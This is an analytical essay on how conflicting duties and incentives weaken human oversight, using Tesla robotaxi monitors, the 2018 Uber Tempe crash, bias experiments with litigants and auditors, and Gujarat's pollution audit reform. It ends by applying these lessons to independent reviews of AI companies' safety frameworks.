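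The operators were told to take back control whenever they were in doubt, a far more permissive rule than Circuit's "only when absolutely necessary". Their trainer, who worked for the company that developed the driving system, said that the team liked the bus to be in autonomous mode as much as possible but that safety came first. He also encouraged the operators to relax a little after the first few tense laps and to override the system less often. He thought they ended up trusting it about the right amount. But a trainer from the developer has an interest in fewer overrides, so an assessment from someone else would have been worth more.

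Operators reported taking over more often with passengers on board, which suggests that looking after passengers did not simply make them reluctant to intervene. In light traffic, they were willing to let an empty bus drive itself for almost the whole route. With passengers aboard, they sometimes retook control before places where they knew the bus tended to brake hard or swerve. One said he did not want to make the riders uncomfortable or leave them wondering what the bus was doing. The operators also took over to keep to the timetable and to avoid holding up other drivers.

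These interventions probably did no harm, and some may have prevented a fall or a rear-end collision. But they make takeovers harder to use as a measure of safety, because an operator who takes over often may be alert to danger or may be smoothing the ride. They also hide the system's faults from passengers. Passengers who never feel the harsh braking will think the bus is better than it is, so the operator is in effect promoting it.

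In other situations the operators became slower to act as they grew used to the bus. At first they took control "for every small reason". By the end of the first service, one would let the bus drift until it started crossing the white line. During the second service, an operator said the bus had gone up onto the kerb at a roundabout earlier that day. He had not intervened at once because it often went close to the kerb and usually corrected itself. The operators probably waited longer because they had come to trust the bus, not because they wanted to make it look good, and the automation complacency experiments would predict something similar. But both causes could easily be present, and interviews can't separate them.

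Flower and colleagues state that both services ran without any safety incidents or near misses, although a bus mounting a kerb might seem to qualify. Perhaps it happened at low speed with nobody nearby, and the project defined incidents more strictly. An incident count still depends on what the people on board think is worth reporting, which is a weakness in any record that relies on staff who are also fond of the system.

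None of the six operators reported difficulty concentrating, and all denied being bored. They found the shifts less tiring than ordinary bus driving. The project began with two-hour turns at the wheel, cut them to one hour because the work felt intense, and returned to two hours within four days. By the second service, most of the operators felt confident enough to work alone, though they wanted frequent crew changes and rest. The bus company agreed to let them choose whether to work alone or in pairs.

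This is the best available testimony that the job is manageable, but it has serious limits. The researchers acknowledge that they had no eye-tracking data or measured takeover times to compare with the operators' accounts, and people do not always notice when their minds wander. The interviewer in the first round also detected a strong wish among the operators to be part of the next stage of the trial, which would have given them a reason to present themselves as coping well. They did mention faults in the bus and their own early fear of it, so they were not only saying what the project team wanted to hear, though it is easier to report a machine's faults than to admit having stopped watching it.

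The operators also had plenty to do. Three estimated that on the first service they had to retake control two to four times on each run of about 12 minutes, or once every three to six minutes, not counting places that always needed manual driving. An operator in Boca Raton, where manual control is supposed to be rare, would have a duller job and might find it harder to concentrate.

The operators said having a colleague to chat with passengers was a benefit, and nobody reported a problem caused by conversation. But the project did not compare paired shifts with solo ones, so we can't tell how much the second person improved monitoring of the vehicle.

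### Tesla's robotaxi monitors

Tesla seemed to take a different approach when it launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. An employee whom the company called a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat and, by most accounts, said little. Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025) reported that many of the first riders tried to talk to their monitors, "with, er, limited success". Most of those riders appeared to be supporters of Tesla, and many were filming, so the monitors would have had plenty of chances to talk.

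The published evidence does not establish that Tesla told its monitors to keep quiet. The news site Teslarati wrote that the monitors "do not interact with passengers", but this describes what they did and does not quote an order. The description is also a little too strong, since riders had to verify their identity with the monitor before setting off. If Tesla did give such an order, it would be a rare example of a company using a rule to separate watching the vehicle from hosting passengers while keeping only one person in the car.

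It remains unconfirmed whether the Austin monitors had orders not to talk to passengers, and Tesla's rules for riders do not answer the question. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* require passengers to behave reasonably towards support staff, but do not mention talking to a monitor or distracting one. Its *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Rider Rules*, which cover rides in which a safety driver sits at the wheel and supervises the driving software, ask passengers not to distract the driver, who must stay focused on driving "at all times". Tesla has therefore recognised in writing that passengers can interfere with supervision, but this request covers a different type of ride and is addressed to passengers, not staff.

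The crash record can't fill the gap. A federal order requires carmakers to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gives the count as of February 2026. The electric vehicle site Electrek later counted 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, after Tesla withdrew its request to keep the crash descriptions confidential. All 17 cars had a safety monitor present.

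The total has since risen sharply. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in federal data up to September 2026, 19 involving cars with monitors and 24 involving driverless ones. Two of the 19 caused injuries, and one put someone in hospital. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) also reports more than 40 crashes. Eight of them involved the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, and a human was supervising in four of those eight.

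The driverless fleet covered nearly two million miles by the end of September, according to Motorhead, which works out at roughly one crash every 80,000 miles. Comparing that rate fairly with the monitored cars' rate would require the monitored cars' mileage on similar roads with similar software. Cars called "driverless" may also still have staff watching them. When Tesla began taking monitors out of some cars in January 2026, The Drive (2026) reported that it had moved them into chase cars that followed behind.

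Even a perfect comparison of this kind would show only whether having a monitor in the car reduces crashes, not whether the monitor's silence helps. Testing that would require comparing monitors who talk to riders with monitors who don't, and if there was a rule of silence, it presumably applied to all of them. Monitors also changed seats during the period. Teslarati reported that when Tesla expanded its Austin service area, riders noticed that monitors had moved behind the wheel, which would have changed what the monitors could see and do.

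Many of the crashes had little to do with the monitor's attention. EVWire, which published descriptions of the first 17, puts the average speed at 5.9 mph. In several, the Tesla was stationary when another vehicle, a scooter or a pedicab hit it. A monitor in a stopped car, much like the Las Vegas attendant, could be fully alert and still be unable to prevent the collision.

In two other cases, a remote operator was driving. According to Electrek (2026), a monitor asked for support in July 2025 because the car would not move forward. The remote operator took control, turned left and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that neither car had any passengers. A rule about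 talking to passengers could therefore have made no difference.

These two crashes raise the question of whether the monitors could have stopped the car. The monitors noticed that the car was stuck and called for help, as they should have, then rode along while a remote operator steered it into an obstacle. They may have had no time to react or no means of overruling the operator, or they may have assumed that a human driver could see the fence. Engadget reports that both monitors were behind the wheel, whereas Tesla had launched the service with monitors in the passenger seat. Where they sat would have made a large difference to what they could do.

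The crash reports also leave out the collisions that monitors prevent, so two monitors could have identical records even if one had prevented ten collisions and the other had faced no danger.

Overseers who don't talk to passengers can also lose attention. In November 2025, Electrek (2025) reported on a video of a Tesla safety driver who had fallen asleep in San Francisco with a customer in the car. The system was rather slow to wake him. Hosting cannot explain this lapse, and conversation with the passenger might have prevented it. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to assume that overseers will keep watching if they are left alone.

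An operator with enough staff could test this directly by randomly assigning monitors to shifts where they are free to talk and shifts where they stay silent, then comparing how late they intervened and where they were looking. Interventions are much more common than crashes, so the operator could get an answer without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

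## Uber's test drivers and the 2018 Tempe crash

Test operators for self-driving cars have a different second job from shuttle attendants. Besides supervising software that is still in development, they help the developers improve it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down until about a second before the impact. The crash provides little evidence that helping the developers takes attention from the road, even though Uber had given one operator the work of two about five months earlier. It does provide considerable evidence of how a company's management can weaken oversight.

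### What the operators did

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had 40 cars and 254 operators in Tempe. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists the operators' duties. They had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, ready to take over. They also collected data for the engineers, reported on how the software performed, and dealt with the public "as an ambassador for Uber's self-driving technology". Until November 2017 they picked up Uber customers too, but the cars no longer carried passengers by the time of the crash, so hosting passengers cannot have distracted Vasquez, the operator in the crash.

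According to the main accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), operators used a tablet mounted on the dashboard to label unusual events outside the car, software mistakes and equipment faults. Adding a label in a moving car took one or two touches, and Uber told operators to do it as soon as they safely could. Whenever an operator took control and started driving by hand, two icons appeared for ten seconds so that the operator could record whether the situation had been hazardous.

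### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined in June 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat alongside, followed the car's path on a laptop and labelled events. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the driver would ideally call out cyclists, pedestrians and signs, and the partner would check whether the software had detected them. Collecting data this way probably helped the driver stay alert by giving them a reason to keep scanning the road.

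Uber switched to single operators in September and October 2017. The person at the wheel took over the labelling, using the new tablet instead of the laptop. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars, and that the tablet had made labelling simple enough for one person. According to Wired, some staff heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, though Uber says cost was not a factor. Employees also recalled leaders demanding that operators "crush miles". By late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week.

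The change also removed a second person who could have spotted a hazard the driver missed, and who would surely have noticed a driver watching television. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that a solo driver would typically test only more mature software, and that colleagues in the training team were "very uneasy".

Two operators whom Uber fired for using their phones told Wired that they would never have done so with a partner in the car. One of them, Adam Caplinger, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Video showed him still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember. Both men have a reason to blame the policy of working alone, but their explanation is plausible. Uber's records are not enough to confirm or refute it, because the company's total of 18 operators caught breaking the phone rule between April 2017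 and February 2018 combines months with two people in the car and months with one.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers about the car programme. He wrote that some drivers seemed poorly trained and that they had damaged cars nearly every other day in February. He urged the company to bring back the second operator and cut the fleet sharply. Uber kept testing, but five days is little time to reorganise a fleet. The email is therefore better evidence that people inside Uber could foresee the risk than that anyone chose to ignore it.

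### The crash

Vasquez was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, on a dry road with street lighting. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The table combines the car's data with video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Holds a speed of about 44 mph | Looks down |
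| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
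| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators said they routinely encountered pedestrians doing so.

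Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it warned the operator and slowed gradually. In signal detection terms, Uber had given the software a strict criterion to reduce false alarms, and relied on the operator to catch the dangers the software missed.

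But the software gave no warning when the delay began, with the car roughly 73 feet from the point of impact. At the braking rate police measured, the car needed about 68 feet to stop, so even a fully alert operator would have had to brake within about a tenth of a second. To avoid the crash, the operator had to notice Herzberg before the software recognised an emergency. An attentive driver could have done so, since the NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond.

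Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, when a British research organisation reproduced the conditions on a closed course, a standard Volvo also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

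### Was the tablet to blame?

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet moments before the crash. If this were true, the crash would be a clear example of work for the developers distracting a driver from keeping watch.

The data contradict what she said. She had last used the tablet more than 19 minutes before the crash, when the software disengaged and she took over, labelled the event and switched the software back on. After that, the tablet showed nothing that needed a response. Its records could not show whether she was merely looking at the screen, but the video shows her gazing towards the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet, where she had put a phone before setting off. She looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one unbroken stretch of 26.5 seconds. Records from a streaming service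 show that her account played a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58.

Her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her right knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The streaming records alone cannot disprove this, because they establish only that the show was playing, not that she was watching it. But their account differs from what she first told investigators, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. If the lawyers were right, a work duty distracted her, but that duty was not the labelling.

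The crash is therefore weak evidence that collecting data distracts an operator. It fits boredom better than overload. Wired reports that the car prompted Vasquez to take over only once in 39 minutes, and that she had already completed the loop about 72 times. The show also began playing before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the drive. She seems to have set out expecting that she would not have to intervene, which looks like automation complacency built up over earlier trips.

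The NTSB concluded that cutting the crew to one had increased the demands on the operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. This is a reasonable judgement about the job, but it doesn't measure what happened on the trip that ended in the crash. Uber's cameras and tablet records could have supported a better test, such as measuring how long operators looked away when labelling an event, or whether operators with a partner watched the road more than those without one.

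### Management's second role

The head of operations at Uber's self-driving division also handled the duties of safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The division had a technical team for the safety of the driving system, but no operational safety division and no formal safety plan. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that staff were supposed to follow Uber's company values instead, one of which was "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter."

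The head of operations had a clear conflict of role. An operations department exists to keep test cars on the road, while a safety manager has to ask whether they should be there. Uber described the move to single operators as an operational decision, and nobody whose only job was operational safety was in a position to challenge it. The investigators did not establish how the head of operations weighed the two duties or whether a separate safety manager would have objected, so the conflict's effect on that decision is an inference.

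The evidence about supervision is stronger. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. If she had driven earlier trips in the same way, a few minutes of video would probably have shown the problem. One supervisor told Wired that managers did not want operators to feel spied on. Wired also attributes the lack of checks to busy schedules and the rapid increase in miles. If that is right, the push for progress did take supervisors' attention away from watching the operators.

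Uber awarded operators bonuses for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and Vasquez received one for the last quarter of 2017. Watching the road could count as professionalism, but none of the three criteria clearly covers it, and a supervisor who never reviews the video cannot judge whether an operator was watching. Uber punished phone use, with dismissal as the stated penalty, but operators had little chance of being caught unless a colleague reported them. There is no evidence that the bonus influenced what Vasquez did that night.

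### What the investigators tied to the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her personal phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, and it traced all three failings to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

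The investigators tied Uber's neglect of the video more directly to the crash than any of its other arrangements. In their view, the switch to one operator made that neglect more harmful because it removed the only person in the car who could have seen what the driver was doing. They discussed the head of operations' double role as part of a missing safety framework and wrote that the consequences were visible in the events that led to the crash. They made no separate finding about the double role. They recorded the bonus criteria without drawing any conclusion from them.

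An analysis on the website Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by showing how badly people supervise automation and then blaming the supervisor. The objection has some merit, because if most people would eventually stop watching, an employer that relies on one of them to keep watching has made a predictable mistake. But streaming a show for a whole trip is much worse than an ordinary lapse, and even Flavio Beltran, an operator fired over a phone photo, refused to compare his conduct with it. The NTSB's account is consistent with failures by both the employer and the operator.

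### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation that May. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph and two people in every car again. The person at the wheel now only watched and took over when necessary, while the person in the passenger seat labelled events and helped watch. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, so checking no longer depended on someone deciding to review old footage.

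Uber also set up a separate safety department and moved the operational safety and training teams into it from operations. The new head of operational safety reported to the head of safety, and the team was independent of the people who developed and tested the software. An internal review urged the company to change how it measured operators' performance to encourage safety and attentiveness. Any employee could now raise a concern and request a suspension of testing, which was useful but did not give employees the authority to stop testing themselves.

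Uber made equally large technical changes. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and revised the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Because Uber changed the crew, the cameras, the management, the software, the route and the speed at the same time, it is impossible to tell from its later record how much separating the roles achieved.

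The crash also influenced the rules in Pennsylvania, where Uber resumed testing. The state's 2018 guidance asked companies testing above 25 mph either to add a second person or to give a lone operator enhanced training. Companies did not have to apply for a permit, but all six companies testing there had applied by the time of the NTSB's report, and all used two operators.

### How the courts divided the blame

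Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within about ten days. Fortune (2018) pointed out that by avoiding civil litigation, the company also avoided a possible precedent on liability for autonomous vehicles. In 2019 a prosecutor from Yavapai County, Arizona, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Yavapai County had taken the case because of a potential conflict of interest in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, according to KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*.

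Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, initially with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

That was wrong as a description of the job, since Uber had also made her a data collector and an ambassador for its technology, but it was close to the truth for the last 19 minutes, when the car had no passengers and she had nothing to do on the tablet. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested the competing accounts of the two phones or examined how far Uber's decisions had made such a crash likely.

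## Experiments on reviewers with a stake in the result

The head of operations at Uber's self-driving division also did the safety manager's job, but nobody can tell from one crash whether someone with only the safety job would have kept two operators in each car. Experiments can come closer to answering this kind of question, because researchers can give the same evidence to people in different roles and compare their conclusions. Some of the most useful come from law, accounting and pollution control.

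### Learning which side you are on

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer tested whether people read evidence differently once they have a side. Autor describes the design in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Each knew that the other had the same file. Before negotiating, each wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the award. The judge had awarded $30,560.

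They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 to them. Delay cost both sides legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied.

Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the file. Others learned their roles only after reading it and making both judgements, just before they negotiated. Everyone negotiated with the same facts and a side to defend, but only the first group knew their side when they read the file.

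In earlier experiments with this kind of dispute, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did, and pairs whose predictions were far apart settled less often. The cause of the failed negotiations remained uncertain, because stubborn people might both make extreme predictions and refuse to compromise. Changing when people learned their roles avoided this problem, because the experimenters decided who knew their role before reading the file.

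*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), a follow-up by three of the four researchers, states that the 1995 experiment had shown the bias to be a cause of failed settlements. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of the whole series, attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. On this account, partisans give less weight to inconvenient evidence as they read, so they never form a fair view to return to. An employee who reviews an AI model is in the same position as the first group, because they know whose model it is before they open the test results.

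The follow-up also tested a remedy, using the same case with 98 business students who all knew their roles before reading. After reading, half were told to list the weaknesses in their own case. Of the pairs who did this, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs. The two sides' predictions of the award differed by an average of under $5,000 with the list and almost $22,000 without it.

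In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, telling people about the bias did not help. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

A company could easily ask its reviewers to write the list of weaknesses. But the experiment showed that the list brought two opposing sides closer together, not that it made either side correct, and an internal review often has no opposing side. The participants were also students bargaining for course credit, though professional training may not do much to prevent self-serving judgements. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, report that earlier research also found such judgements in practising lawyers when they represented a side.

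### Auditors who work for the company they judge

Auditors, unlike litigants, are supposed to be neutral. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience. Each auditor read five cases of debatable accounting, such as a company counting customers' lifetime membership fees as income for a single year. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it.

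The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. This happened even though the cases were hypothetical and nobody had to justify an answer to a client. The auditors also had reasons to be strict. The consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after it was convicted of obstructing justice. Years of experience made no difference to their answers.

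The gap is modest, and the wording of the cases may explain part of it. In two of the five cases, only the investor's version asked for an objective appraisal. The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company when it was their employer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accounting rules gave no clear answer in these cases, so although the results show that the role changed the auditors' criterion for approval, they do not show which group's criterion was better.

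Two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, did have a benchmark, the $14 million at which eight professors of accounting and finance had valued a fictional company. In groups of four, two people played the company's buyer and seller, and the other two acted as their agents. After advising their side, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation. The experimenters told them to be as impartial as possible and offered an extra $3 for a valuation within $3 million of the benchmark. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

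In the first of these two experiments, some agents received a flat fee, others shared in their side's gains, and the rest hoped that their client would reward them with more business. The type of payment had no significant effect on their private valuations, but there were only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the second, every agent received a flat fee and had a financial reason to value accurately, yet the two sides' valuations still differed by about $5 million. The agents' conflict of role was enough to bias their judgement without a conflict of interest.

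Agents who never met the person they represented favored that person's side less than other agents did, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. If the difference is real, keeping reviewers away from people who want a particular answer might slightly reduce their bias.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may instead have wanted their private valuations to match the advice they had just given. This possibility makes the experiments weaker evidence about private belief, but it matters less when applying the results to real companies, where a reviewer may already have told colleagues that a launch is on track.

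### Why disclosure and good intentions may not be enough

The agents knew that their roles had influenced them, but not by how much. In the experiment that varied their pay, their estimates of their own bias accounted for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two sides. In the other experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were that close. A reviewer who sincerely tries to correct for bias would probably correct too little. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, propose moral seduction theory to explain why professionals are often unaware of how much conflicts of interest have compromised them.

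If an evaluator discloses that the developer paid for a report, readers have to guess how much to discount it. This is even harder for them than for the evaluator, because they know less about how the evaluator reached the conclusion. Disclosure is more useful when readers can turn to a different evaluator. Cain's dissertation is largely about the shortcomings of disclosure, including the psychology behind them.

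Moore and colleagues are also sceptical of legal penalties. They argue that penalties work on people who choose to mislead, whereas much bias is unintentional, and that a distant, uncertain punishment has less influence than a client in the same room. Scientific American is more hopeful about accountability. It suggests that accountability may reduce bias when other people can observe the outcome and strongly expect accuracy, but warns that defending a decision can make people more convinced it was right.

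### How the pollution audits in Gujarat worked

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the conditions auditors worked under instead of urging them to be honest. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and then sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

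Under the rules, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for false reports. But a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

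*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the regulator agreed to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The experiment included all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit these audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

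Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay the same.

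Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central pool |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
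| Repeat particulate readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" results in audits over repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particulates, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. It did not eliminate them, since auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

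Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the new system. It also can't have come from extra income making auditors less tempted to cheat, because that would have affected their work at both groups of plants.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, while the fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

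The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely imposed its most severe penalties on plants slightly over a limit, but it closed plants, or threatened to, in more than 70% of cases with readings above ten times the limit. Accurate audits made a difference to the plants that risked the most severe penalties, so the gains depended on a regulator with the power and willingness to impose them.

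The size of the reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to believe the extreme readings were genuine because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though both figures depend on strong assumptions. Two years is also too short to tell whether the people repeating the measurements would eventually have colluded with the auditors.

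### Which parts deserve the credit

The experiment gives strong evidence for the whole package but does not show what each part contributed. Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and repeat measurements all began together, and there were too few plants to test them separately.

The evidence for a separate effect is strongest for the accuracy bonus, because it began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell gradually during the first year, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, since every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time and something else could have changed that season.

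There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently checked reported more accurately at the plants they audited under the old system, presumably because they now thought that work might be checked too.

Random assignment and central payment ended the auditors' dependence on the plants, but the effect of each cannot be measured separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient even with central payment and repeat checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work, and auditors could easily pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work. This reasoning is convincing, but it means that someone who copies only one part cannot expect the results of the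 full reform.

Gujarat's auditors also differed from the agents who valued the fictional company, because many of the auditors had probably invented readings and must have known it. Pay and inspections can discourage deliberate falsification, but an honest reviewer who has read the evidence selectively doesn't know there is anything to correct. The Gujarat results therefore do not refute Moore and colleagues' scepticism about incentives. But a repeat measurement can still expose an honest mistake, which gives it an advantage over a warning or a code of ethics.

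### How far this applies to AI

Some outside reviews of AI companies could resemble Gujarat's old system. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside reviewers assess whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and another AI company, G42, had already committed to commissioning such reviews. A company that commissions a review chooses and pays the reviewer, unless someone else takes over those tasks. Gujarat's auditors were outsiders too, so hiring an outside firm does not by itself make the findings accurate, though Homewood and colleagues point out that people are more likely to trust findings from an independent reviewer.

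AI evaluation has few specialist firms, which might make evaluations more accurate. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be accurate in a concentrated market, but add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without regulation.

The clearest parallel to a repeat pollution reading is a test that someone else can run again. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests, a second team with the same model, prompts and settings could check a random sample. Others can also partly check a review of whether a company followed its own framework, for example by looking for a test that the framework required before release. But Homewood and colleagues distinguish these compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, in which reviewers judge whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough for the risks. They warn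 of measurement problems even in compliance reviews.

Reviewers judging adequacy have no set standard comparable to the legal limit for particulates. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker, and a third opinion would not settle who was right. Paying reviewers for agreeing with a second reviewer could make matters worse, because each would have a reason to predict the other's answer instead of reporting their own.

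Waiting to see what happens is also a poor check on a reviewer's estimate when the feared harm is rare. Suppose each release has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, but a biased reviewer puts it at 1%. Ten releases would still all pass without serious harm 35% of the time, compared with 90% if the reviewer were right. Ten good outcomes would therefore favour the biased estimate by a factor of about 2.6, even though it was ten times too low.

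Credit ratings may be a closer match to AI than pollution is, because they also involve judging complicated products. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one rating agency, in which an internal surveillance team judged certain complex investments more accurately than the team closer to the business. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. AI companies could keep a similar record by having two teams, one without commercial duties, judge a model separately before release, and then comparing their forecasts with the faults that users and attackers later found. This would work best for common faults and would reveal little about catastrophes.

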